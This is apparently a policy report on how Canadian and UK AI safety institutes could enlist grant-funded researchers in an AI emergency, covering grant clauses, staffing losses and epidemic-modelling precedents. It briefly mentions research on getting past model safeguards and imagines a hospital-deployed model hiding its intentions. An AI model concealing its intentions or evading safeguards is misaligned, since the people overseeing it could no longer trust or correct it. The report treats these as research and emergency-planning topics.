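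The council's scientists are federal employees, so a manager can give them a new task without negotiating with a charity or a university. Sharing sensitive information with them would presumably also be easier. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, lists C$95 million for a secure computing facility that the council will lead with the government's IT agency. Once the facility is running, it could be a safe place to test a dangerous model. If the emergency involved a cyberattack or a weapon, a minister should start with the council.

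Its weakness is probably its small size. The Canadian institute's original budget was C$50 million over five years. If CIFAR's C$27 million came out of that, the department's office and the council's projects shared the remaining C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year. At C$200,000 a person, that would pay for about 23 people if none of it were spent on anything else. The council could reassign some of its other AI researchers, but they may know little about frontier models.

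The council has a representative on CIFAR's Research Council. A government scientist who needed an expert on rare failures could learn about Jiang from that colleague in a few minutes.

### What the 2026 strategy added

The Government of Canada's June strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), did not create an emergency role. Its C$50 million expansion of the institute will pay for model evaluations, technical research and tracking emerging risks. The strategy mentions monitoring and reporting AI incidents as a way of showing people which systems are safe, and it commits the government to working with frontier companies to protect critical systems from cyber threats. But it does not say who would investigate a serious incident or whether outside researchers would take part. The OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry updated in July,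 likewise describes an institute that evaluates models, develops tests and coordinates with other countries.

It is also unclear whether the C$50 million is new. ISED calls it "additional" in its briefing note, which would bring the total to C$100 million. Counsel Public Affairs, a consultancy, lists it as money from the 2024 budget, which also funded the institute's original C$50 million. The official note is the better source, but a planner should not assume the institute's staff will double.

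The response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how a minister currently seeks help from the Canadian AI safety institute. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to write a report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said he would ask the institute to examine it and advise his office, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. By 10 April the institute was working on its own report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. This was close to an emergency request for the institute's help, but there is no public sign that the institute brought in CIFAR's researchers.

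Some of the programme's researchers could have helped with the Tumbler Ridge case. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson 2026) lists work at Mila on the dangers of companion chatbots and on safeguards for vulnerable users, which is much closer to that case than most research on frontier models is. The safety institute may have consulted these researchers privately. If it didn't, the most likely reason is that nobody was responsible for considering it.

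A minister can also reach some researchers without going through CIFAR. In April 2026, for example, Solomon was on a panel with Bengio and the head of Mila. Bengio chairs a government advisory group that helps set the institute's research priorities, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. These personal connections might produce an answer within an hour, but they would work less well for reaching a researcher the minister has never met, such as a statistician in Edmonton.

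Canada could also get help from the United Kingdom. The two countries renewed a partnership between their institutes in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes plans to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Borrowing even three or four testers from the much larger British institute could noticeably help Canada. But the two governments are only exploring exchanges, and a model that failed in Canadian hospitals would probably be failing in British ones too.

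In November, Canada signed an international declaration on AI safety and security alongside other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). This may make the companies easier to approach, but signing the declaration does not itself give testers access to their systems.

### Whether CIFAR's independence is worth the extra link

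The case for independence is strongest when the government has a stake in the answer. Canada wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and it has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer, to explore using the company's tools in public services. If one of Cohere's models failed and ISED announced that it was safe to turn back on, many people would reasonably wonder whether the department was protecting its own strategy. The same finding would be easier to believe from professors whose research the department does not direct, although the department would still have funded it.

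Independence probably also helps with recruitment. Some academics who would accept a CIFAR grant might refuse to work under a minister's direction, especially if they could not publish. The programme generally makes its research public, so CIFAR and the researchers would need to agree beforehand on what to hold back if the results explained how to trigger a dangerous behaviour.

Going through CIFAR seems unlikely to add much delay. If CIFAR was willing, a co-director could write to every relevant researcher in a morning, and would know better than a civil servant whom to ask. The universities' approvals and any new award agreement would take longer, but the government would face much the same delays if it funded the professors directly.

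The government can't be certain of getting the help it wants through CIFAR, which could refuse or decide to study a different question. But bypassing CIFAR would not give a minister control over the professors, who would still work for universities and could still refuse. Going through CIFAR therefore seems worthwhile in most emergencies, except for work that needs classified information or orders that people have to follow. Canada already has the National Research Council for that work.

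## What the UK grant terms allow in an emergency

Clause 2.4 of the standard grant agreement for the Alignment Project lets the UK's science department (DSIT) change what a team is working on by giving it reasonable written notice. NIST and CIFAR do not seem to have this power over their researchers. DSIT could probably use the clause to move a willing team onto a closely related emergency within a day or two. It would be little use with an unwilling team, and many of the projects it covered have probably finished.

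### The three schemes

Computer Weekly reported that ministers announced up to £8.5 million for the first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants. Each project could receive up to £200,000, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, an FAQ for applicants that AISI published under its old name, the AI Safety Institute. The 20 projects therefore cost at most £4 million. AISI planned a second phase of larger grants but does not appear to have announced any. The project leads are based in the UK, which would help if officials wanted to meet them in person in London, although up to 30% of each grant could go to partners abroad.

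The Challenge Fund has a total budget of £5 million, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*. Grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects, but AISI does not appear to have published the actual number. The fund supports research on cyber-attacks, the misuse of AI, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and failures in systems such as healthcare and finance. These subjects are close to what officials would work on in the first week of an emergency, so a list of the fund's grant holders may be the one they would most want.

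The Alignment Project is much larger. It had £15 million when it opened in July 2025 and £27 million by the time the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first 60 projects in February 2026. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If the full £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received £450,000 each on average.

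Many of these projects are not closely related to emergency work. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a way to train models that gives more predictable results. Officials probably wouldn't want to consult either team on the first day of an emergency, but they might later want advice on the rules for bringing a model back into use or on what went wrong in its training.

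There are no second-round grantees to call, because AISI has dropped its plan for a second round. It had said in its February announcement and in *Our priority research areas* that applications would open in the summer. On the programme's home page, *The Alignment Project*, AISI now says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### What DSIT can change, and how quickly

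A grant funding agreement is the contract that sets out what a grant may be spent on and how either side may change or end it. DSIT publishes the standard agreement for the Alignment Project. Clause 2.2 requires the recipient, usually a university, to spend the money only on the funded activities and forbids it to change them. If a professor moved her team to work on a failing model without asking DSIT, the university would be in breach, and DSIT could in principle demand the money back. Even a willing grantee therefore needs DSIT's agreement before using the grant for emergency work.

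Clause 2.4 gives DSIT a quick way to agree to changes, because it lets DSIT alter the funded activities, including their scope and the amount of the grant. Under the agreement's rules of interpretation, "including" does not limit the clause to those two examples. DSIT could therefore add money as well as work, which NIST cannot do for members of the US consortium.

The university apparently does not have to sign anything. Clause 28.2 requires both sides to sign most changes, but it makes exceptions. These appear as "paragraph 0 or 0" because the cross-references in the published copy are broken. One of them is almost certainly clause 2.4, which would otherwise have no purpose.

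DSIT can send the notice by email, and it takes effect the day it arrives, or the next working day if it arrives after 5 pm. It goes to the project's research lead, and the university has already confirmed that this person may make decisions on its behalf. In the best case, AISI could email a professor at 10 am and her team could start that morning. A US consortium member that wanted to add a researcher would have to wait for NIST to draft an amendment.

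The agreement does not define how much notice is "reasonable". A day would probably be enough if the team was willing and the new work was similar to the old. If the change meant cancelling experiments or buying equipment, a university could fairly ask for a few weeks.

The terms also require the recipient to keep DSIT's confidential information secret, so AISI could share some of its own findings without negotiating a new agreement. Sharing the developer's logs would still require permission from the developer, and the agreement doesn't clear anyone to see classified material. AISI can also offer Alignment Project teams dedicated cloud computing, so some of them may already have the computing power for a large test, which the Canadian grantees mostly lack.

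The published agreement is a slightly rough template from the first round. It still has a drafting comment beside the list of defaults, and its bank details form is set up for United Arab Emirates dirhams. The official page, the AI Security Institute's *DSIT-AISI Grant Funding Agreement*, offers a single PDF, and there is no sign of a revised version. The signed agreements are probably similar, because AISI told applicants that the terms were typically not negotiable. But a planner should ask DSIT for a signed copy and check that it still contains clause 2.4.

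### Whether emergency work would still be research

DSIT awards these grants on the condition that the work is research-based and non-commercial (clause 16.2). Under the covering letter, grantees also must not use the money for economic activities, which broadly means selling goods or services in a market. The legal power to award the grants, in a 1965 act on science and technology, is also for supporting scientific research.

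Cabinet Office rules make a similar distinction between grants and contracts. A department gives a grant to support work that the recipient wants to do and that benefits the public, but it is supposed to use a contract to buy a service for itself. An official who used clause 2.4 would therefore need to consider what kind of help they were requesting in the notice.

| What an official might ask a team to do | How well it fits a research grant |
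|---|---|
| Find out what in the model's training produced the failure | Well; this is ordinary alignment research on a new example |
| Run the team's existing test on the failing model | Fairly well, if the team also learns something about its test |
| Check the developer's repair by Friday and report a pass or fail | Badly; commercial testing firms sell this service |
| Search a hospital's records for affected patients | Very badly; the agreement also assumes that neither side handles personal data for the other |

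Whether clause 2.4 covers a change also depends on the original project. Suppose a team is already studying how to detect models that hide their intentions, and a model used in hospitals starts hiding its own. Adding that model to the study would be a change of scope by any normal reading. Moving Silverstein and Ganguli from training methods to hospital chatbots would look more like cancelling one project and starting another, and their university could reasonably object that the clause was never meant for that.

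Grants normally fall outside VAT, but payments for services usually don't. Under clause 26.1, any VAT that turns out to be due comes out of the grant. If a team received £30,000 for emergency testing and the tax authority treated it as payment for a service, the university could owe £5,000 of that in VAT.

During a serious emergency, few people would worry much about whether a test was research or a service. A cautious lawyer at the department or the university is more likely to raise the question before the work starts. DSIT could avoid the problem by buying the testing under a separate contract, since procurement law allows a department to skip the competition in cases of extreme urgency. But the university would then have to review and sign a new contract, so DSIT would lose much of the speed that makes clause 2.4 attractive.

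### What happens if a team refuses

Either side can end the agreement on 30 working days' notice (clause 23.6), which is six weeks. A university would therefore still be bound throughout the month when outside help would matter most, even if it gave notice on the first day. The exit right does not defeat clause 2.4 by itself, but it lets a university limit how long it puts up with a change it dislikes.

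It would be easier for the team to stay and do very little. DSIT could treat this as a failure to make satisfactory progress, which would allow it to suspend payments, end the grant or demand repayment. But if the problem is fixable, DSIT must first explain it and give the team a reasonable opportunity to fix it, and the emergency might be over by then. Punishing a university this way would also make other researchers less willing to take AISI's money.

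The university's control over its own staff is a bigger limit. The agreement is between DSIT and the university, so the researchers have promised DSIT nothing. DSIT also pays only for the time they spend on the project. If the grant covers a tenth of a professor's time, a change of scope redirects about half a day a week, compared with five days for a postdoctoral researcher who works on the project full time. Clause 2.4 therefore mainly redirects junior researchers' time, and a well-known senior researcher would still need to be released from teaching and other duties.

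Slow payment could put off smaller organisations. DSIT pays monthly, after the recipient has done the work and paid for it. Claims are due by the tenth working day of the next month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving them. An organisation might therefore wait more than ten weeks to be paid for work it did at the start of a month. A large university would hardly notice the delay, but a small non-profit that had hired extra people for the emergency might struggle. AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases, but it has to write this into the agreement.

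The recipient also carries the legal risk under clause 25.2, an indemnity like the one in the US consortium's agreement. A university's lawyers might well want DSIT to waive it before a redirected team starts work.

Clause 2.4 is therefore more useful for permitting emergency work than for ordering it. AISI should first phone the team and ask whether it wants to help. If it does, the notice removes the ban on changing the project and lets the grant pay for the work.

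### Asking only for advice

AISI can get advice from grantees without changing the project. Clause 5.3.4 lets grantees charge the cost of "expert scientific and academic advice to inform government policy" to a research grant. A decision on whether to switch off a model that hospitals use would surely count as policy. Similar clauses cover evidence to parliamentary select committees and independent advice to government that fits the aims of the grant.

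This would work best on the first morning of an emergency. An AISI researcher could phone six grantees, describe the failure, and ask what might be causing it and how to check. Each call might take an hour. The clause applies only if the grant manager considers the grant a research grant, but the grant manager is AISI's own research lead, who could decide this immediately.

The clause covers the cost of giving advice but does not require anyone to give it. A week of experiments probably would not count as "advice", so AISI would need to send a clause 2.4 notice if a conversation turned into hands-on work.

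### How few projects the terms may cover

DSIT's agreement applies only to the Alignment Project grants that DSIT funds. Other members of the coalition can use their own agreements, with different terms. These members include research funders, charities, the Canadian bodies that paid for some of the awards, and AI companies. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. For-profit applicants may receive venture capital in exchange for shares instead of a grant. AISI's announcement of the 60 projects does not list each project's funder, so a planner would have to ask AISI which ones clause 2.4 covers.

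OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all support the project, and their money could cause a separate problem. If an OpenAI model failed, a team with an OpenAI grant might know a lot about it, but people would have reason to doubt the team if it reported that the repair worked. AISI could still ask such a team to suggest tests for others to run.

The bigger problem is that clause 2.4 lapses with the rest of the agreement when a grant ends. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects that the institute funded directly, and six to 24 months for projects in the programme generally. DSIT's template has space for six monthly payments. A six-month project that started in March 2026 would have finished by September. The recommended length was not a strict limit, so a few DSIT projects may still be running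 in December 2026, but most of the current projects are probably on other funders' terms.

The Challenge Fund might add some experts. Contracts Finder (2025), a notice on the government's website for contract opportunities, lists a separate international grant agreement among the fund's documents. The fund also belongs to DSIT, so its terms are probably similar, but a planner should check. The notice gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date, so the dates may be placeholders. If the start date is right, some projects could still be under way.

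The Systemic Safety Grants use the standard terms of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that helped run the scheme. AISI's additional conditions contain nothing like clause 2.4. Any change to the agreed spending needs negotiation and written consent, and AISI ruled out extensions except in very limited circumstances.

One of those conditions could still be useful. AISI may occasionally ask for information outside the normal reports, and grantees must use "all reasonable endeavours" to provide it promptly. In English contracts this usually demands more than the "reasonable efforts" that US consortium members promise. AISI presumably wrote the condition to monitor the grants, but if a model failed in hospitals, AISI could also use it to ask a healthcare project what it had learned about how hospitals use such models. It could not use the condition to ask for new experiments.

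AISI's grants page still describes the 20 systemic projects as in their delivery period, but it also advertises a webinar in June 2025, so the description may be well out of date.

### How long a new grant would take

If the existing agreements have expired, AISI might consider making new grants, but its normal process would be far too slow. The table adds up the stages AISI has published for the Challenge Fund and those in the timetable for the first Alignment Project round on the government's grants website (*The Alignment Project*).

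| Stage | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| AISI shortlists the applications | 2–4 weeks | 1 week |
| Applicants write a full proposal with AISI's help | About 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| AISI decides | Up to 4 weeks | 3–5 weeks |
| Both sides sign the agreement | No published time | No published time |
| Kick-off meeting | Up to 2 weeks after signing | Up to 2 weeks after signing |
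| Longest total | 12 weeks, plus signing | 12 weeks, plus signing |

Signing could take a while because the university has to find someone with the authority to sign. DSIT's template also makes payment depend on Treasury approval, unless DSIT waives this condition. Some teams then have to recruit. AISI allowed applicants to include recruitment in their timetables, which is sensible for research but would take too long in an emergency.

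The Alignment Project seems to have taken much longer than planned. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and AISI expected to tell applicants the results between 5 and 19 November. It announced the 60 projects in February 2026, about three months after the later date, though it may have told the winners earlier. It also had a good reason to take longer, because new partners were joining the coalition and bringing another £12 million.

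In an emergency, DSIT could drop most of these stages. Under Cabinet Office rules, departments should normally hold a competition for grants, but exceptions are allowed, so AISI could offer a short grant directly to a team it already knew. Only the signing and the kick-off would remain, which might take a week or two if everybody hurried. This is too slow for the first few days but could work for the month-long investigation.

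Private funders can move faster than AISI's published timetable, though not fast enough to make much difference in an emergency. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new research non-profit, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. An urgent grant of £50,000 should be much simpler, but somebody would still have to decide whom to fund, and the quickest way to do that is to ask a person who already knows the researchers.

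### What a research sponsor knows

At AISI this person is the research sponsor. AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a sponsor from its staff, based on the subject of the proposal. In the first Alignment Project round, sponsors had about a month to help applicants improve their methods, plans and budgets. AISI kept sponsors off the panel that assessed the final applications so that they would not argue for their own teams. After the award, a sponsor typically has a monthly call with the team and may arrange meetings to discuss its results.

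After six months of this, a sponsor would know who on the team does the experiments and whether their code works. No other part of the British arrangements gives AISI this knowledge. A researcher is also much more likely to help at short notice when asked by somebody she talks to every month than by an official she has never met.

Sponsors will also know some applicants who did not receive grants. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and announced 60 projects, so sponsors may have spent several weeks with about 40 unsuccessful teams. Those teams have no obligation to AISI and might be a little disappointed with it, but some of them are probably very good, and a sponsor could phone them as easily as the grantees.

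The host university is a less reliable link to the lead researcher than the sponsor at AISI is. If she moves to another university during the project, the agreement ends, but the sponsor still has her phone number. If the sponsor leaves AISI, the agreement continues and DSIT keeps the monthly reports and a list of contacts, but it loses the person who knows which contacts to call.

### The departures to Resolution

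AISI has already lost some of these people. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's Alignment Team had joined with Timaeus, a research group that studies the theory of how AI systems learn, to found a non-profit called Sequent. It soon changed its name to Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it, and the other founders from AISI are Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. More researchers from the Alignment Team are joining them, according to Resolution's founding announcement.

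These departures matter more than the same number would elsewhere in AISI, because the Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project. Holness-Tofts led its strategy and operations, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. AISI has therefore lost the person who probably had the best overview of all 60 projects and some of the people most likely to have been sponsors.

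There is no public count of the sponsors who left. If, hypothetically, ten sponsors had shared the 60 projects equally and three had moved to Resolution, 18 teams would have lost their main contact at AISI. New sponsors could take over the monthly calls, but they would have had little chance to get to know the teams if most of the DSIT-funded projects were ending around the same time.

AISI promised a second round in February but later dropped it, and has not said why. The loss of the people who ran the first round is an obvious possible reason, but AISI could equally have been short of money or have changed its priorities. It is still hiring for alignment work. Its *Current openings* includes a vacancy under Alignment for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents and how to reduce them. Whoever gets that job could be very useful in an emergency, but will need time to build the contacts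 that Irving and his colleagues had.

More staff could move to Resolution, which wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and says it pays well above what non-profits and universities normally do. It may also recruit some of the grantees, who have the skills it is looking for. Its largest office will be in Berkeley, California, so some people who used to work in the same office as AISI's testers will be eight time zones away.

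The knowledge still exists, though, and Resolution may add to it. Its grant includes a small budget for funding outside alignment researchers, so its staff could be in regular contact with some of the same teams. Resolution also expects some people to work remotely from London. If AISI needed to know which grantee to call about a failing model, it could phone Irving or Holness-Tofts and would probably get a good answer within the hour. But they no longer have any duty to AISI, and someone on AISI's own staff would have to send the clause 2.4 notice, preferably someone the grantee's team already knew.

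## How epidemic modelling networks responded when governments called

Epidemic modellers use mathematics to estimate how far a disease will spread and what might slow it down. In past outbreaks, governments relied on university modellers they knew mainly through research grants and advisory committees, so these outbreaks are probably the closest precedent for how the AI networks would respond. In Britain, the best-connected groups started work within days, some before anyone asked. The government paid them little or nothing extra, and by the second year many of the modellers were exhausted.

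### MIDAS and the 2009 influenza pandemic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds the Models of Infectious Disease Agent Study (MIDAS), a network of modellers. Its stated purpose included helping officials, which made it closer to an emergency network than any of the three AI networks is. *The Model Repository of the Models of Infectious Disease Agent Study* describes seven research groups and a central informatics group, whose aims included giving policymakers "reliable and timely information" to prepare for outbreaks.

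The 2009 influenza pandemic was a chance to see whether the MIDAS network worked in an emergency, but there appears to be no published record of how many of its researchers the government called, who called them or how soon they started. The evidence of what the researchers changed is mostly indirect.

Some of the most useful modelling seems to have happened before the emergency. According to *Infectious disease pandemic planning and response*, many assumptions in the policy documents officials used in 2009 came from models built before the pandemic. Researchers can therefore help in an emergency without anybody calling them, if they have already studied the right problem. An AI institute might gain more from funding a study of how hospitals could safely switch off a model than from being able to call the grantee during an emergency.

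MIDAS money also helped to pay for *Economic Cost and Health Care Workforce Effects of School Closures*, a study of a question that comes up in any influenza pandemic. But the Office of Naval Research, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a separate NIH award also funded the study, so it is hard to say how much of it to credit to the network. Academics were certainly in touch with officials at the time. University modellers wrote *Studies Needed to Address Public Health Challenges of the 2009 H1N1 Influenza* (Van Kerkhove, Asikainen and colleagues, 2010) with staff from the World Health Organization and the CDC. Their collaboration is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that governments called on the modellers for help.

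The record doesn't seem much better for later outbreaks. Edmunds (2023), in *First Witness Statement of Professor John Edmunds*, told Britain's COVID-19 inquiry that he is on the MIDAS mailing list and gets a newsletter every few months. He is one of Britain's leading modellers, but he did no work with or for MIDAS during the pandemic. This is no criticism of the network, since he was busy with work for his own government, but an American official counting the names on the list would have included him.

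By 2024 the CDC had its own forecasting centre and a national modelling network, perhaps because the US government no longer wanted to depend on research grants alone. But *Improving modelling for epidemic response* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2025) mentions high turnover in recent US initiatives.

### SPI-M and JUNIPER in COVID-19

Britain's response to COVID-19 is much better documented. SPI-M is a committee of modellers, most of them academics, that advises the health department in normal times. In an emergency it becomes SPI-M-O and reports to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) notes that the government had already convened the committee for influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014.

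The table combines their dates for early 2020 with those Edmunds gives for his group at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). It also includes the approximate date the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse joined SPI-M, which he gave to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 20 January | SPI-M co-opts Woolhouse, who was not a long-standing member |
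| 21 January | LSHTM's COVID-19 working group meets for the first time |
| 22 January | SAGE meets about the virus for the first time |
| 27 January | SPI-M meets about the virus for the first time |
| 31 January | The UK has its first two confirmed cases; LSHTM has already estimated that each infected person infects two or three others |
| Early to mid-March | LSHTM sends SPI-M and SAGE its estimates of how different restrictions would work in the UK |
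| 23 March | The government bans non-essential contact |

The LSHTM group started before the committee did. Edmunds and his colleagues could see by mid-January that the government was likely to need them, and some were already working on the outbreak. They set up the working group to find more people and stop them duplicating each other's work. The group reported to nobody, and joining was voluntary, although each person needed a line manager's agreement.

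More than 60 people were active in it at its height, all from a research centre that had 156 people on its internal messaging system in 2023. Perhaps two in five took part, though the centre may have been smaller in 2020. A member of the US AI consortium that wanted to involve as many people would first have to name each of them in its agreement with NIST.

SPI-M grew from a small number of modellers to about 50 who regularly attended its weekly meetings. Many of the newcomers probably joined through personal contacts. One modeller, whose evidence the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, began attending on 27 March because a colleague, Matt Keeling, had suggested it to the committee's academic chair, Graham Medley. Nobody seems to have published how many people declined, but the share who agreed was probably very high, since the chair would mostly have heard about people who wanted to help.

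Officials used the government's formal lists of experts to find the first SAGE participants, but their needs soon went beyond those lists, according to the Government Office for Science's *SAGE Checkpoint Review* (2023), an internal review from the middle of the emergency. They then filled new subgroups from their own departments and from participants' networks, with no formal process for bringing people in until May 2020. Recruiting this way was quick, but the review warned that it put diversity and breadth of expertise at risk.

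Angela McLean, then chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence, was one of the most useful recruits, though her main role was not to build models. In late March the government's chief scientific adviser asked her to chair SPI-M alongside Medley, and she chaired her first meeting three days after her appointment. Medley told the inquiry that her appointment greatly improved dealings with the government, because officials came to understand what models could and could not do. McLean later arranged for two of the modellers to work part-time with the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 taskforce, where they could hear its questions directly (McLean 2023).

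The committee estimated the growth of the epidemic every week, made short-term forecasts, and examined policies such as contact tracing and reopening schools. Its forecasts were also useful as a stopgap. Medley (2022), in *A consensus of evidence*, recalls that by June 2020 most of the organisations using them could make their own. Outside experts can hand work back to an institute in the same way if it builds up its own staff while they help.

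It is much harder to show how the modelling changed the government's decisions. Brooks-Pollock and her colleagues, who were SPI-M contributors, accept that its effect on the national response is difficult to quantify. Edmunds thinks the government wasted much of the roughly six weeks it had to prepare, though he stresses that he was watching from outside. The modellers also lost time, because they did not expect ministers to consider anything as drastic as a lockdown and so spent little of the early period studying one.

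In its submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Government Office for Science, which runs SAGE, argued that the advice was as robust as it could realistically be and that nobody had offered the inquiry a convincing alternative to the system. This seems fair, at least on speed. Experts who were ready in January could not make ministers act before March, and a better list of experts would not have changed that.

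JUNIPER, a consortium of university modelling groups funded by UKRI, the public research funder, seems to have supported some of the same people who contributed to SPI-M rather than a separate reserve. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* had only JUNIPER-funded authors, and at least three of them, Ellen Brooks-Pollock, Leon Danon and Lorenzo Pellis, contributed to SPI-M. There does not appear to be a count of how many people JUNIPER supplied, and a planner who added its members to SPI-M's would count some of them twice.

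### RAMP's 2,000 offers

In 2020 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, appealed for help from anyone with modelling or computing skills through a scheme called Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP). Ackland, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues (2022), in *The Royal Society RAMP modelling initiative*, report about 2,000 offers, some from individuals and some from whole research teams. Almost all the volunteers had PhDs. RAMP had no budget, so they worked for free, in their spare time or while on furlough.

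The existing modelling groups could not take on so many people. RAMP gave them more than 15 person-years of help at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. At 220 working days a year, 15 person-years is 3,300 days, or less than two days for each offer. Some volunteers presumably stayed for months, while others never started. RAMP does not seem to have published how many people it used.

That total leaves out volunteers who worked outside the established groups. Some wrote models from scratch, including one at Durham University that simulated the UK person by person. About 150 people formed a Scottish consortium to study ways out of lockdown, according to *Visualization for epidemiological modelling*. In May 2020 the consortium asked for help presenting its results, and more than 20 people from 11 universities and two companies volunteered.

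Much of the most useful work needed no knowledge of epidemics. Volunteers sped up existing code, checked it for errors and reviewed scientific papers. Researchers were publishing results before peer review, so somebody had to work out which ones the government could rely on. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, who were well placed to judge as SPI-M contributors, call this reviewing "essential".

Ackland and colleagues conclude that Britain has thousands of volunteers who could start within days if somebody can organise them fast enough. They had good reason to be proud of RAMP, but they do not name a government decision that it changed. Organising the volunteers was the difficult part. The Royal Society attracted 2,000 offers of help because scientists trusted it, but each established group still had to find somebody to explain its code to the newcomers.

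### What the existing ties provided

The modellers' greatest advantage was probably that many SPI-M contributors had worked together for years. They all understood the methods, so they could assess each other's results immediately, and three large groups that normally competed took an active part. But people could also contribute without these connections. When Brooks-Pollock and colleagues mapped who had published with whom, 16 of the listed contributors had no links to the others.

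A complex model normally takes six months to several years to develop, but in early 2020 shared methods helped groups get results within days. Most adapted something they already had, such as a model of how influenza spreads between places. The committee also tried to get at least two independent analyses of each policy question, which helped it catch mistakes. It could only do this because several groups had usable models at the same time.

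Trust between the modellers and the government took longer to build. Medley describes a "fence" between them, because officials could not freely share what they were considering. The modellers sometimes had to guess the policy before they could model it. By his account, it took until January 2021, a year after the committee first met, for the relationship to become close enough to direct the modelling towards the government's realistic options. Some participants never heard how officials had used their advice, and the Government Office for Science found that this had hurt their motivation.

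Canada has a smaller example of this working well. In late January 2020, academics in Saskatchewan began building a model of the outbreak. On 16 March, four days after the province's first confirmed case, they gave their first presentation to the people they were advising. *Early COVID-19 Pandemic Preparedness* credits this speed to the early start and to previous health projects, through which many of those people already knew the modellers and their methods. Canada's national network for pandemic modelling, Pan-InfORM, had also tried to build such relationships. *Ten years of Pan-InfORM* dates the network's first workshop for modellers and policymakers to 2008.

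The ties helped least with access to data. Edmunds recalls that access was patchy for the first few months and that some groups could not contribute fully to SPI-M as a result. This was partly because the government had classified some of the data too highly for academics to see. Membership of SPI-M did eventually help. *Modelling the medium-term dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in England*, for example, used some data that its authors received as SPI-M members and that never became public. But when mpox spread in 2022, the modellers again struggled to get data, even though many of the same people and organisations were involved.

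### Who paid, and what the work cost the modellers

Work for SAGE and SPI-M was voluntary and unpaid. Academics still received their salaries, so in practice their universities and research funders paid for most of the emergency work. The government later gave some universities money to release staff, but McLean describes the sums as mostly quite small. According to the Government Office for Science's *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups*, the government also paid for cover for the teaching and other duties of the key participants who had the least time. These arrangements did not depend on a written emergency duty like those in some health research contracts.

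The research grants that kept the modelling going did not fit the emergency well. UKRI approved applications quickly, but its emergency grants lasted 18 months at most and could not be extended, while the epidemic went on for more than two years. LSHTM also had a European Union grant, which came through even faster and lasted three years. Much of LSHTM's advice to the British government in the second half of the pandemic therefore depended on that grant.

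LSHTM found it almost impossible to recruit and train new people, so it moved experienced staff from other projects. Most of those projects' funders agreed to a pause, but usually for only one year and with no extra money. Staff then had to go back to their old work just as the government wanted advice on ending lockdown and, later, on new variants. An AI institute could easily make the same mistake. AISI's power to change a project would let a grantee start work on an emergency, but somebody would still have to pay for the original research afterwards.

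A small number of people carried much of the burden. Edmunds attended 97 SAGE meetings, 99 of SPI-M's main meetings, 91 related ones and 74 of another advisory group, in addition to doing research. That is 361 meetings, or about three a week for more than two years. Extra people were hard to use because the existing staff were too busy to train them. RAMP's 2,000 offers show that many scientists were willing to help, but there were too few people who could already do the job and too few with time to teach it.

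*Improving modelling for epidemic responses* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2024) reports a discussion among 27 people from the British modelling response about their experience. Participants reported burnout, depression and anxiety at every level of seniority. Teams often relied on one or two people for key tasks, and these people found it hard to say no. Many researchers were on short contracts, and some of their best work did nothing for their careers because it was confidential or went out of date before a journal could publish it. Seventeen of 18 respondents said not enough was being done to improve future responses.

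The workshop's participants were self-selected and mostly from London and the south-east, so their views may not be typical. But few people who had left the field attended, so the workshop may have missed some of the worst experiences. Some advisers also faced abuse from the public, and openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told* reports that members of SAGE needed counselling and security advice.

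McLean is more positive about unpaid work. She thinks the groups' reliance on goodwill was partly a strength, and doubts that the participants could have done much more if the government had paid them. Many had spent their careers preparing for a pandemic and expected to be involved. Some SAGE participants also worried that payment would make them look less independent.

She is probably right that money would not have got more hours out of people who were already working through their weekends. But with enough money in February 2020, a university could have hired a lecturer to take over an adviser's teaching, or a project manager to help new staff settle in. Paying the university rather than the adviser would also have reduced the worry about independence.

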